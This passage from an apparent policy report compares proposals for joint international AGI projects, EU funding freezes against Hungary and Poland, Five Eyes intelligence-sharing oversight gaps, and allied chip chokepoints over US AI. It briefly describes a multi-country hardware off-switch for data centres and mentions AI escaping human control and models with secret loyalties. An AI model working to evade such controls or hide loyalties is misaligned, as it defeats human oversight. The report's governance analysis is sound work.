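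Bostrom relies on property law because it is old and well tested, unlike an organisation invented for AGI. Rich and politically connected people in many countries would own shares, so they would have personal reasons to resist a seizure. Mining companies do something similar when they bring prominent local families into a project in a country with unreliable courts. He also argues that his model could begin at once because the present situation already resembles it, whereas a treaty would take time and the governments joining an Intelsat for AGI would have to raise enormous sums.

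Bostrom answers the charge that this is undemocratic by comparing it with an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any would score about 0.96, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But a project that belonged equally to the citizens of MacAskill's nine founders would score about 0.91, so Bostrom's proposal has no advantage over such a coalition by this measure. The comparison also equates a share with a vote, but shareholders cannot vote a president out of office, and the richest 1% own nearly half of the world's wealth.

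Foreign shareholding is a weak check on abuse by the host government, mainly because shareholders have influence over the company but little over the state that regulates it. Foreign investors with voting shares could not have lifted the Commerce Department's order when it cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026. They could have sued in American courts or asked their own governments to complain, but many would have been content as long as the company's profits recovered. Their financial interest also gives them no particular reason to object if a president uses the company's models to watch his opponents.

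Bostrom proposes putting some data centres and weights abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its promises. He also describes an off-switch in more detail than MacAskill does. Each participating country would regularly send the data centres a signed electronic message, and the data centres would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold their messages at the same time to stop the machines, so no single ally could do it. As with MacAskill's switches, engineers would have to build this into the hardware so that soldiers in the building could not undo it.

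Foreign governments might still prefer an Intelsat for AGI. Bostrom accepts that a treaty between states might seem more legitimate to them than a company based in someone else's country. A treaty would also leave them more of the money, since the host country normally collects most of the tax on a company's profits. A company could come first and a treaty later, though by then the host government might have less reason to sign.

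### Washington, committees and monopoly

The United States would have to give foreign governments power over its most valuable technology. MacAskill thinks allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and he lists threats they could make, from closing their markets to withholding chip-making equipment. He suggests that they form a bloc first, as the Europeans did before negotiating over Intelsat. He admits that many of these threats go far beyond what governments would do now. They become more plausible if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because a country that believed it was about to lose all its power would take greater risks. But MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, in which case the project would appeal to them mainly as a way to share costs.

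Washington's partners have some reason for doubt, because American senators found Britain's veto over the atomic bomb intolerable in 1947. A foreign off-switch on American soil would be harder to accept, since an ally could use it without relying on Washington to keep a promise. MacAskill's plan could start without a hostile power's consent, unlike the Baruch Plan of 1946, but its members would still have to persuade China to stop training frontier models or deal with its refusal. MacAskill says his plan carries a greater risk of racing or conflict with China than a project run by the United Nations would.

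Critics of joint projects expect committees to be slow. To avoid this, MacAskill proposes giving the allies a say in only a few important decisions and letting the United States run everything else. In Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough review that took about 20 hours, Hadshar finds that this kind of weighted voting helps get powerful states to join. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, refused to adopt it and never got the United States as a member. But weighted voting leaves weaker members more exposed to exploitation, and members comply less with the resulting decisions.

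Organisations also tend to have their strictest voting rules for money and security. NATO requires unanimity, and the International Monetary Fund needs 85% of votes to change its members' quotas. An AGI project would involve a lot of money and affect every member's security, so the allies would have grounds to ask for more than MacAskill offers. If they got it, the project might be too slow to respond when a model behaved dangerously. A sensible compromise would let a few members halt a training run quickly but require most members to agree before it resumed.

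The monopoly may be the hardest part to defend. MacAskill wants one so that the project can pause without a competitor overtaking it. That advantage could outweigh everything else for someone who thinks AI is likely to escape human control. But there might be no rival lab left to expose a secret loyalty, as Hadshar and Davidson warned about a single Western project. Governments could still send their own experts to inspect the models, and the eight allies would have a strong motive to do so, but MacAskill's draft does not give them that right. It also lacks two provisions of the 1964 Intelsat terms, which let members inspect one another's cost records and called for an impartial tribunal to settle legal disputes.

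The governments would also profit from the organisation they were supposed to oversee. Intelsat's owners, mostly state agencies or national telephone monopolies, were in the same position. GAO reported that many of them could influence which satellite companies operated in their countries and had a financial reason to keep Intelsat's competitors out. They also generally charged large markups on its services. In MacAskill's project, the members who shared the profits would decide whether a country that wanted its own frontier lab was still in good standing.

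Intelsat's customers eventually got alternatives. Countries launched domestic and regional satellites, the United States authorised private competitors in 1984, and companies laid fibre-optic cables that carried telephone calls more cheaply. By contrast, under MacAskill's treaty, a member that lost confidence in the project would need the project's approval to start its own frontier lab.

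## How the European Union and the Five Eyes have checked their members

MacAskill's joint project is only a proposal, but its proposed founders already belong to groups of democracies with long records. Germany and the Netherlands are in the European Union, whose 27 members share laws, courts and a budget. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted communications and other intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The EU eventually put heavy pressure on a member government that national courts could no longer restrain, while the Five Eyes alliance has sometimes made it easier for governments to avoid their own courts.

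### One friendly vote

Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. His government then systematically undermined the courts, the media and civil society, as Csaky (2025) describes in *Freezing EU funds*. Poland's Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, also politicised the courts and took over the public broadcaster.

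Article 7 of the EU's treaty sets out how member governments can respond when one of them threatens the EU's values. With the European Parliament's consent, four-fifths of the governments can declare a clear risk that a country will seriously breach those values. This declaration carries no penalty. The governments can impose one only if all of them except the accused agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. A large majority can then suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote on EU laws.

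The European Commission, the EU's executive, began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto any penalty against the other. An accused country loses its vote only in its own case, so two offenders can protect each other indefinitely. Hungary lost Poland's protection when Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party in October 2023, but within months Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not agree to punish Hungary.

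Unanimity would be hard to reach even without such pacts. If each of the 26 other governments independently had just a 5% chance of protecting the accused, the chance that none of them would do so is 0.95 to the 26th power, or about 26%. In a project with nine members, where the accused has eight partners, that chance would be about 66%.

For years most of Orbán's partners did not want to punish him anyway. Kelemen (2026), in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, blames the European People's Party for this, the alliance of centre-right parties to which Orbán's Fidesz belonged until 2021. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats were the alliance's largest member, and she worked to block meaningful sanctions while German carmakers expanded in Hungary.

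*Sanctioning democratic backsliding in the European Union* proposes two reasons why the EU began to impose penalties in 2021. Once people in other countries knew what was happening in Hungary and Poland, mainstream parties could win votes by supporting sanctions. The two governments had also begun to disrupt cooperation between members, which gave the other members their own reason to object. If this is right, partners are more likely to act against abuses that affect them, and they might have little reason to act against a government that used AI only to watch its own citizens.

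### Withholding money

In December 2020 the EU adopted a conditionality regulation, which lets it withhold money from members that damage the rule of law. The governments decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a decision normally takes at least four governments with more than 35% of the population. Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth of the population, so they could not protect each other under this rule. They argued at the EU's Court of Justice that the regulation was a way around Article 7, and lost in February 2022.

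The regulation is narrower than the Commission first proposed. It covers only breaches that affect the EU budget in a "sufficiently direct way", so it works better against rigged public contracts than against the harassment of journalists. But two other rules allowed the Commission to withhold money without a vote by member governments.

| Rule | Who can withhold money | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
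| Conditionality regulation | Governments, by qualified majority | €6.3 billion | None |
| Recovery fund, set up after Covid, which pays only once a country meets agreed conditions | The Commission | €10.4 billion | €59.8 billion |
| Rules for cohesion funds, which help poorer regions and require respect for fundamental rights | The Commission | €21.9 billion | €76.5 billion |

The €6.3 billion was part of Hungary's €21.9 billion. Csaky puts the totals at €32 billion for Hungary and €136 billion for Poland, about a sixth of each country's annual GDP.

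Hungary responded by passing judicial reforms, and in December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion. Hungarian civil society groups called the reforms "makeshift solutions". The release coincided with Orbán dropping a threat to veto funding for Ukraine, and critics, including the European Parliament, suspected a deal. If there was one, Orbán had used the threat of a veto on Ukraine funding to escape a penalty he could not veto. Poland recovered its money in early 2024, soon after a new government took office and proposed reforms. A year later the president, an ally of the old government, was still blocking most of them.

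Political scientists have found that the freezes had some effect, but less than their size would suggest. *Money for nothing?* (2025) concludes that the freezes moved both governments and their publics more than any earlier measure, but that the EU gave in and released money before any meaningful change. Holesch and Portela (2025), in *Money Talks?*, examined how credible and costly the penalties were, and found funding freezes and ordinary court cases only partially effective, though more effective than Article 7.

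Penalties may be most credible when they take effect without another vote. At the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion in EU funds, because EU rules cancel money that a country cannot access within two years. The Court of Justice had also fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking asylum law, and the Commission deducted the fines from Hungary's EU payments. But even an automatic penalty may be too small, since Orbán had still not complied by February 2025, when the fines had reached €443 million.

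The freezes also hurt people whom the EU wanted to protect. According to CEPS's *Orban's defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026), the Hungarian government still controlled the money that arrived, and there is evidence that it discriminated against its opponents, notably the city of Budapest. Students lost access to the Erasmus exchange programme because the government had put their universities under political control. Democracies that cut off a member's access to advanced AI would have a similar problem, since the judges and journalists investigating its government might lose it before the army did.

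CEPS doubts that the EU could simply send the frozen money to more deserving recipients. People who lose nothing have less reason to press their government to change, and it is hard to tell which universities and towns are innocent when they have to get along with the government to survive. CEPS would rather the government lose the money for good after a fixed period, and the EU then spend it on supporting democracy in the same country.

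### What ended Orbán's rule

On 12 April 2026, Hungarians voted Orbán out after 16 years in power. The new Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 53% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. Turnout was 79%, the highest since the end of communism.

Kelemen argues that pressure from Brussels was crucial. He says Orbán had used EU money to enrich his friends and keep their support. In his account, the freeze began to break up this network and helped slow the economy, and voters who had tolerated corruption while their living standards rose stopped tolerating it. He was answering an editorial in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that had concluded that democracies work without "moral finger wagging from Brussels".

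The timing makes it doubtful that the freeze caused most of the slowdown. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, dates the stagnation to 2022. But Hungary could keep spending money from the previous EU budget until the end of 2023, and the Commission released the €10.2 billion just as that money was running out. In February 2025, Csaky found that the freeze had not yet strained the government's finances. High inflation must therefore explain much of the early damage, though the missing money probably mattered more in the last year before the election.

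Voters also had reasons that had nothing to do with Brussels. In February 2024 they learned that Hungary's president had pardoned a man involved in a child abuse case. She resigned. Magyar, whose former wife had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, broke with the government and accused it of massive corruption. Most other opposition parties later withdrew from the election to avoid splitting the vote. Orbán had designed the electoral system to reward the largest party, which he expected to be his own, and it gave Tisza 71% of the seats.

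The freeze had its clearest effect on the campaign. *What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe* (Csaky, 2026) describes recovering about €17 billion of frozen funds as Tisza's central economic promise. Magyar could tell voters roughly what Orbán's conduct had cost them and how to get it back. The freeze also does not seem to have turned voters against the EU. An interview published by Global Voices (2026) cites a late March survey in which most voters saw Russian interference as the main foreign threat to the election, ahead of interference by Brussels.

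Outside pressure therefore weakened Orbán and gave his opponents something to offer, but only voters could remove him. They could do so because Hungarian elections were still "free but unfair", as Csaky puts it. Opposition parties could organise, and Orbán accepted the result. A government that could use AI to identify and disrupt its opponents might not leave voters that opportunity. The EU also acted very slowly, withholding no money until Orbán had been in power for 12 years. Democracies might have much less time to restrain a government that was leading an intelligence explosion.

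The change of government quickly achieved what the freeze had not. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that Hungary's new government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation. On 13 October the member governments ended the 2022 measures, releasing €4.2 billion and reopening Erasmus to the excluded universities. They had originally frozen €2.1 billion more, which is about what two years of permanent losses would come to. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that in November the Commission found Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a further €10 billion.

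Magyar now has his own two-thirds majority. Kelemen thinks Hungary may need such power to dismantle Orbán's system, but it also leaves Magyar with few domestic checks, and the EU is paying out the money that would give it leverage over him. In *Hungary, Poland and the rule of law*, Mortera-Martinez and Tordoir consider money a good way to defend the rule of law in the short term but not in the long run.

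### Questioning the Commission

The EU is itself a kind of government, and citizens need to be able to question what it does. In 2023, the Commission released €10.2 billion for Hungary after deciding that the country's courts were now independent enough. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AG*, the Commission did not publish that decision, so citizens could not read its reasons and had little chance to question them.

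The European Parliament, however, took the Commission to court. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, recommended annulling the decision to release the funds. The press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) summarises her view that reforms must be in force and working before the Commission pays. She also says the Commission must show that the country has met each condition, so that judges can review the decision and all EU citizens can understand it. Her advice does not bind the court, and it came more than two years after the decision.

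People outside the EU's institutions find it harder to bring such a case. When the Commission set Poland's conditions in 2022, five of its members objected that the conditions did not require Poland to obey all of the court's rulings on judicial independence. Four European associations of judges sued (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In 2024 the EU's General Court held that the associations had no standing to sue and dismissed the case without deciding whether they were right.

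These are serious gaps, but unlike the Five Eyes alliance, the EU has a parliament that can sue the executive or dismiss it by a two-thirds vote, and a court that can cancel the executive's decisions.

### Intelligence that belongs to someone else

Britain and the United States signed the agreement behind the Five Eyes in secret in March 1946, and the other three countries joined over the following decade. The governments did not publish the text until 2010. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister from 1984 to 1989, wrote in a foreword to Nicky Hager's book *Secret Power* (1996) that it was an outrage that officials had told him and his ministers so little about the country's part in the system.

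Five Eyes members put pressure on one another, usually over military and foreign policy. When David Lange's government in New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons, the United States cut back the intelligence it gave the country. The alliance has no equivalent of the EU's Article 7 and no common body to decide whether a member is abusing its powers.

Intelligence agencies share material on the understanding that the recipient will not pass it on without the supplier's consent. This is called originator control, or the third-party rule. It protects sources. If the American National Security Agency (NSA) tells Britain what it has learned from a tapped phone, a careless disclosure could reveal the tap or get an informant killed. Without the rule, agencies would share much less.

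But a judge or a parliamentary committee can also count as a third party. Suppose the NSA sends a report to GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, and a British parliamentary committee asks to see it. If GCHQ applies the rule strictly, it has to ask the NSA first, which lets an American agency limit what British legislators can learn about GCHQ.

Germany is outside the Five Eyes, but the NSA had given its foreign intelligence service search terms to run on the communications the service collected. Some of the terms targeted European governments and companies. When a committee of the German parliament asked for the list, the government refused because Washington had not consented, and had a retired judge inspect it instead. The Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016. In 2020, in a case about foreign surveillance, the same court required Germany's agreements with other services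 to ensure that German overseers do not count as third parties, from whom shared intelligence can be withheld.

A country can also withhold intelligence to restrain a partner. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States information about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean, because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied the story. If it was true, Britain avoided taking part but did not stop the strikes, since the United States had other sources.

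### The Binyam Mohamed case

In 2010, a British court had to decide whether it could publish American intelligence without American consent. The case concerned Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian living in Britain. Pakistani officials arrested him at Karachi airport in April 2002, and an officer from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, questioned him in Pakistan. He said that interrogators in Morocco later tortured him, and the United States eventually held him at Guantánamo Bay.

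In 2008 Mohamed faced a possible death sentence from an American military commission, and he asked the High Court in London for documents that would support his account. The judges ruled in his favour, and their judgment included seven short paragraphs summarising what the CIA had told MI5 about his treatment in Pakistan. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, asked them to leave the paragraphs out because the United States had warned that it might reduce intelligence sharing, which could put British lives at risk.

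On 10 February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to release the paragraphs. They described sleep deprivation, shackling and threats, treatment that the High Court judges had thought could readily be called cruel, inhuman and degrading. The appeal judges considered the originator's control important but not legally binding on them. An American judge had already published findings about Mohamed's torture, so there was little left to keep secret. Miliband told Parliament that he would have won without that disclosure.

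The ruling therefore depended a good deal on a court in the country whose secrets were at stake, although American courts often accept their government's secrecy claims. Parliament then passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stopped courts from ordering the release of intelligence material in cases like Mohamed's and let the government rely on secret evidence in civil cases without showing it to the other side.

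The same Act strengthened Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which in 2018 published its inquiry into the treatment of detainees. The committee found 232 cases in which British officers had continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment. In many cases, Britain had obtained answers through interrogations that its own officers could not lawfully have carried out. The committee ended the inquiry early because the prime minister would not let it interview all the officers it wanted to.

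### Asking a partner to listen

In 2007 a Canadian Federal Court judge ruled that he had no power to approve spying abroad by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). In 2009 CSIS persuaded another judge, Richard Mosley, to let it intercept the communications of Canadians who were abroad, on the basis that Canadian staff would do the work from inside Canada. CSIS then asked Five Eyes partners to intercept the same people's communications, which Mosley had not authorised, and did not tell him.

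Mosley learned of this almost by accident. In August 2013 the commissioner who reviewed Canada's electronic intelligence agency recommended in his public annual report that the court be given more information about help from foreign partners. Mosley read the report and called the government's lawyers back. That November he found that CSIS had deliberately kept information from the court, and that his warrants did not allow CSIS to ask foreign agencies for help. He also worried that a foreign government might use what it intercepted to detain or harm a Canadian.

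An appeal court agreed with him. In 2015 the Canadian parliament gave CSIS the power it wanted to spy abroad, even where this broke another country's laws, but required it to get a judge's permission first. This is a reasonable outcome, though it depended on a watchdog publishing a hint and a judge noticing it.

Britain had a similar argument after June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about two American programmes. Prism obtained data from internet companies, and Upstream took it from cables. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups suspected that GCHQ was getting material from the NSA that it would have needed a warrant to collect itself. They complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases against the intelligence agencies and takes some evidence in secret.

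In a closed hearing, the government described its internal rules. GCHQ could ask a foreign partner for unanalysed intercepted messages without a warrant if, for example, GCHQ could not feasibly collect them itself, provided it was not deliberately evading British law. The tribunal published a summary of these rules and in December 2014 ruled that the arrangements were lawful. In February 2015 it ruled that they had been unlawful before the summary was published, because the public had had no way of knowing the rules.

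This was the tribunal's first ruling against an intelligence agency since its creation in 2000, but GCHQ did not have to change how it used American data, because publishing the summary had made the practice lawful. In June 2015 the tribunal also found that GCHQ had broken its own procedures when handling communications it had intercepted from two human rights groups. The tribunal misidentified one of the groups, and soon afterwards had to write to the parties to say it was Amnesty, one of the complainants.

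Several of the groups also went to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court found that Britain's bulk interception, which collects huge numbers of messages before anyone selects which to read, violated the right to privacy. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, and the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. Analysts could also search for a particular person without prior approval from within the agency. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

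The court did not condemn bulk interception as such, and by 12 votes to 5 it found no violation of privacy in the way Britain received intelligence from the United States. Britain was responsible for what it requested and how it used what it received, but it did not control how the NSA had intercepted the messages. The court said governments must not use such requests to evade their own duties. It has no authority over the United States, so it could review only Britain's side of the exchange.

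None of these judgments found that GCHQ had deliberately used the NSA to get around British law, and the Intelligence and Security Committee had called that accusation unfounded in July 2013. The popular claim that the Five Eyes routinely spy on one another's citizens as a favour therefore goes beyond the evidence. But Mosley's ruling shows that an agency can use its partners to do what its own judge has not approved, and a court can rule only on requests it knows about.

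### When several governments are responsible

In November 2018 the intelligence watchdogs of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland warned of an "oversight gap". Their countries' agencies exchange data, but each watchdog can inspect only its own country's side, and secrecy laws stop the watchdogs from comparing what they find. Each might conclude that its agency had behaved properly, even though nobody had examined what the agencies had done together.

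A related problem for victims is that a court may decide another body is responsible. In March 2000 an unexploded bomblet from NATO's air campaign killed a boy in Kosovo and badly injured his brother. Their father complained to the European Court of Human Rights that French soldiers in the international peacekeeping force had known about the bomblets and failed to mark them. In 2007 the court declined to hear the case. It held that clearing the bomblets was the responsibility of the United Nations, over which it had no authority, so it did not consider whether the French soldiers were to blame.

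In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a state can be responsible for what its soldiers do on a UN mission, even if the UN may also be responsible. When Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica in July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers made three Bosniak men leave the UN compound, and the Serb forces killed them. The Netherlands argued that the UN had been in command. The court held the Netherlands responsible because it had effective control over what its soldiers did.

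A joint AI project could easily produce such cases. For example, an American official might ask the project's model, running in a British data centre, to identify the organisers of a protest in Canada. An American court might say that foreigners abroad have no constitutional claim. A British court might treat the request as an American matter, and a Canadian court would struggle to get evidence from either government. The Dutch approach would make the United States responsible for the request and Britain responsible for letting its data centre carry it out. The project's treaty could adopt that rule and let the protesters sue in any member's courts, but they would still have to find out what had happened.

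### Votes, secrecy and money

Whether partners restrain a member depends partly on the voting rule. The EU could act against Orbán once a small group of friendly governments could no longer block it. Under MacAskill's draft, enforcing the treaty against the United States would require American votes, which makes it a weaker check than the EU's Article 7, under which the accused member cannot vote. Even majority voting may not help if the accused can offer not to use its veto on another subject in return for leniency, so a joint project would need to keep enforcement separate from its other negotiations.

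Withholding money works only against a country that needs it. Hungary received more from the EU budget than it paid in, and Csaky asks whether a freeze would bother a richer member that paid in more than it received, such as France or Germany. The United States would be the largest investor in a joint project, so its partners would have to withhold something other than money. The EU used its funding to demand cleaner government in Hungary, but the United States, the largest supplier of intelligence in the Five Eyes, used that position in Mohamed's case to discourage a British court from revealing abuse.

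Secrecy may matter most, because it determines whether voters can take part. Hungarians knew roughly how much money the EU was withholding and why, so Magyar could campaign on getting it back. British and Canadian voters could not object to arrangements they had never heard of, and even the courts depended on leaks and chance to learn about them.

A joint project would have good reasons for secrecy too, since it would have to protect model weights and dangerous findings from hostile states and from its own members. Kelemen writes that Orbán's government passed confidential EU discussions to the Kremlin, and a government that did the same with weights could do far more harm. The project would need to be able to cut off a member's access quickly, without unanimity. It could still follow the German court's ruling of 2020 and give each country's overseers a right to see what their government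 shared and received.

The members' own interests would make it harder for them to check one another in a joint AI project. Most EU governments gained little from Orbán's corruption, yet they took 12 years to withhold money. Intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes gain from one another's surveillance, so they have little reason to expose it. Governments that shared a joint project's profits and relied on its models would similarly have little reason to expose one another's abuses.

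## Countries without frontier labs and the leverage they hold

The United States cannot make advanced AI chips without its allies' help. This gives several democracies some power over American AI without any treaty or shared institution, and a president cannot remove that power by executive order. These allies cannot, however, restrain Washington by freezing its funds, as the EU did with Hungary under Viktor Orbán.

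This power is crude because a country that makes an essential part can refuse to sell it but has no resulting right to inspect a lab, read an order or hear the reasons for one. The country must also be willing to accept what it would lose by refusing.

### Machines, chemicals and memory

The circuits on the best chips are too fine to print with ordinary light, so manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that do this. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2026) quotes a New Yorker account of how they work. Lasers hit droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors from the German firm Zeiss gather the light and direct it onto the blueprint of the chip, while a constant stream of hydrogen keeps tin off the mirrors.

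Japan supplies much of what goes into a chip factory besides the EUV machine. Its companies lead in silicon wafers and in photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that take the printed pattern. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with photoresist for EUV printing. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The American company Micron makes it too, so this is the least complete of the three chokepoints.

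A national champion does not always give its government leverage. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and distinguishes where a company has its headquarters from where the work happens. For example, Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but Switzerland itself hosts only one. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its work establishes government control by itself.

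The Dutch government has legal leverage over ASML because the company needs export licences, but the United States does too. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, and American rules cover some chip equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Korean memory factories also use American tools. If the allies began withholding parts, the United States could withhold some of the components needed to make them.

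### Taiwan

Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026, and reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. On those figures, Taiwan has more leverage over American AI than any other democracy.

Of the countries with leverage over frontier AI, Taiwan is the least able to use it. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan depends on American weapons, which American law provides for, and on the hope that American forces would come to its aid, which the law does not guarantee. If Taiwan's government stopped chip exports to protest how an American president was using AI, it would be risking the country's survival to defend the rights of people elsewhere.

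Taiwan's chips probably influence American policy by giving Washington a strong reason to defend the island. That reason will weaken as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona, which it is doing partly under American pressure.

### What a cut-off would do

A Dutch or Korean embargo on the United States would have to go through Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML ships most of its EUV machines to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and Korean memory chips usually go to Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to Nvidia's processors. To deprive American labs of chips, the Dutch would have to stop supplying another democracy or persuade it to stop supplying the Americans.

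How soon American labs noticed would depend on what the allies withheld. New lithography machines take months to install and test, and chips take months more to make, so labs might not feel the loss of new machines for a year or longer. Withholding memory or photoresist would affect them sooner, once factories had used up their stocks. ASML could probably do the most damage quickly by refusing to service the machines it has already sold, which need constant maintenance and spare parts.

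An embargo could slow an intelligence explosion that depended on building more chips, but it would hardly affect what a president could do with the chips already in data centres. If the stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, a complete halt in production would leave American labs with half of what they had expected after one year and a quarter after two. They would still have their existing chips, apart from any that wore out, and better software would let them do more with those chips each year. Searching phone records for the organisers of protests, for example, would take a tiny part of the computing power the United States already has.

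Withholding chips or chipmaking parts would do serious harm to both sides. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion, much of it on AI infrastructure that is of little use without chips. But chips are South Korea's biggest export, American troops help defend the country, and European armies rely on American intelligence. The United States could retaliate in any of these areas. As MacAskill notes for Forethought, a threat to withhold chipmaking parts has to be credible. A government that could not withstand the retaliation would struggle to make a credible threat.

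So far allies have mostly used these chokepoints on Washington's behalf. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it and Japan restricted other chipmaking equipment, in both cases after American pressure. When the United States cut its allies off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they had an obvious occasion to threaten retaliation, but in public they mostly protested. *The Awareness Gap*, a post on Anton Leicht's blog, considers Dutch export controls on ASML's machines as a way to slow AI down, and calls the idea an appealing "desperation move" that might not be in the economic interest of the Netherlands or the EU.

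Japan once used a chokepoint against another democracy. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japan made around 90% of the world's supply of two of them. The factories kept running on stockpiles and alternative suppliers, South Korea began making more of the chemicals itself, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. EUV machines would be much harder to replace than these chemicals, but the United States has far more money than South Korea to spend on replacing them.

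Farrell objects that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure. The Dutch experienced this in the autumn of 2025, after they took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China stopped exports of the company's chips from its Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short within weeks. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, which suggests that a chokepoint doesn't require a product as complex as an EUV machine.

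### Four possible worlds

How much an ally needs this leverage depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) say that countries outside the two AI superpowers should plan around the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or freely downloadable ones. Less than two weeks before the June order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The paper cites the reversal as evidence that much of the world depends on Washington's whims.

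Carnegie calls the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". The table places Carnegie's other three scenarios where their names suggest they belong. The last column is this report's inference from the two variables and the supply chain, not Carnegie's.

| Progress | Gap | Scenario | Leverage allies would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Most valuable, and most likely to provoke retaliation |
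| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Strong at first, then weaker as the US replaces suppliers |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Some hold on chip supply, but less need to bargain for models |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Modest, and seldom needed |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy. Labs have learned to prevent distillation, and export controls have kept American chips ahead of China's. National security agencies press the government to restrict the best models, and the world divides into countries that have them and countries that do not. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy think a position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future but most valuable in the most dangerous ones, and Chokepoint World is the clearest example. American labs would want every chip they could get, so a supplier could ask for a lot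 in return. But a government that thought it was months from a decisive lead might do almost anything to keep the chips coming.

If the gap is large but progress is slow, the United States could still ration its best models, perhaps giving close allies more than others. Allies would have time to organise and bargain, but the United States could use that time to build factories and find substitutes, as South Korea did after 2019.

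When American models are only slightly better than the ones other countries can run on their own computers, those countries have much less to fear from an American cut-off. If progress is also fast, their main problem is reorganising their economies quickly enough, and if it is slow, they can concentrate on using AI well. In both cases the United States has less power to abuse abroad. But an American president could still use the slightly better models to abuse power at home, and allies' access to good models would not prevent it.

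The gap between open and closed models is currently small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Raschka's figure leaves out any stronger models that labs have not released, so the gap that matters to a government could be wider. According to *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, advanced AI stays within reach of second-tier states mainly because open models keep catching up. The institute expects a growing contest between firms protecting their models and others copying them.

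An ally that used this fallback against the United States would depend on China. Raschka calculated that the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. China cannot take back weights that others have downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones.

The leverage of countries without frontier labs also depends on what AI turns out to be useful for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that great powers can keep their systems to themselves if the main benefits are military. If the benefits are mainly economic, a lead is worth little until companies, and ideally allies, use the technology. Allies would then have some leverage as customers.

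### Building models together

Allies could depend less on American models by building their own, but no country other than China has come close to matching them. Brookings compares several efforts, and the difference in scale is very large.

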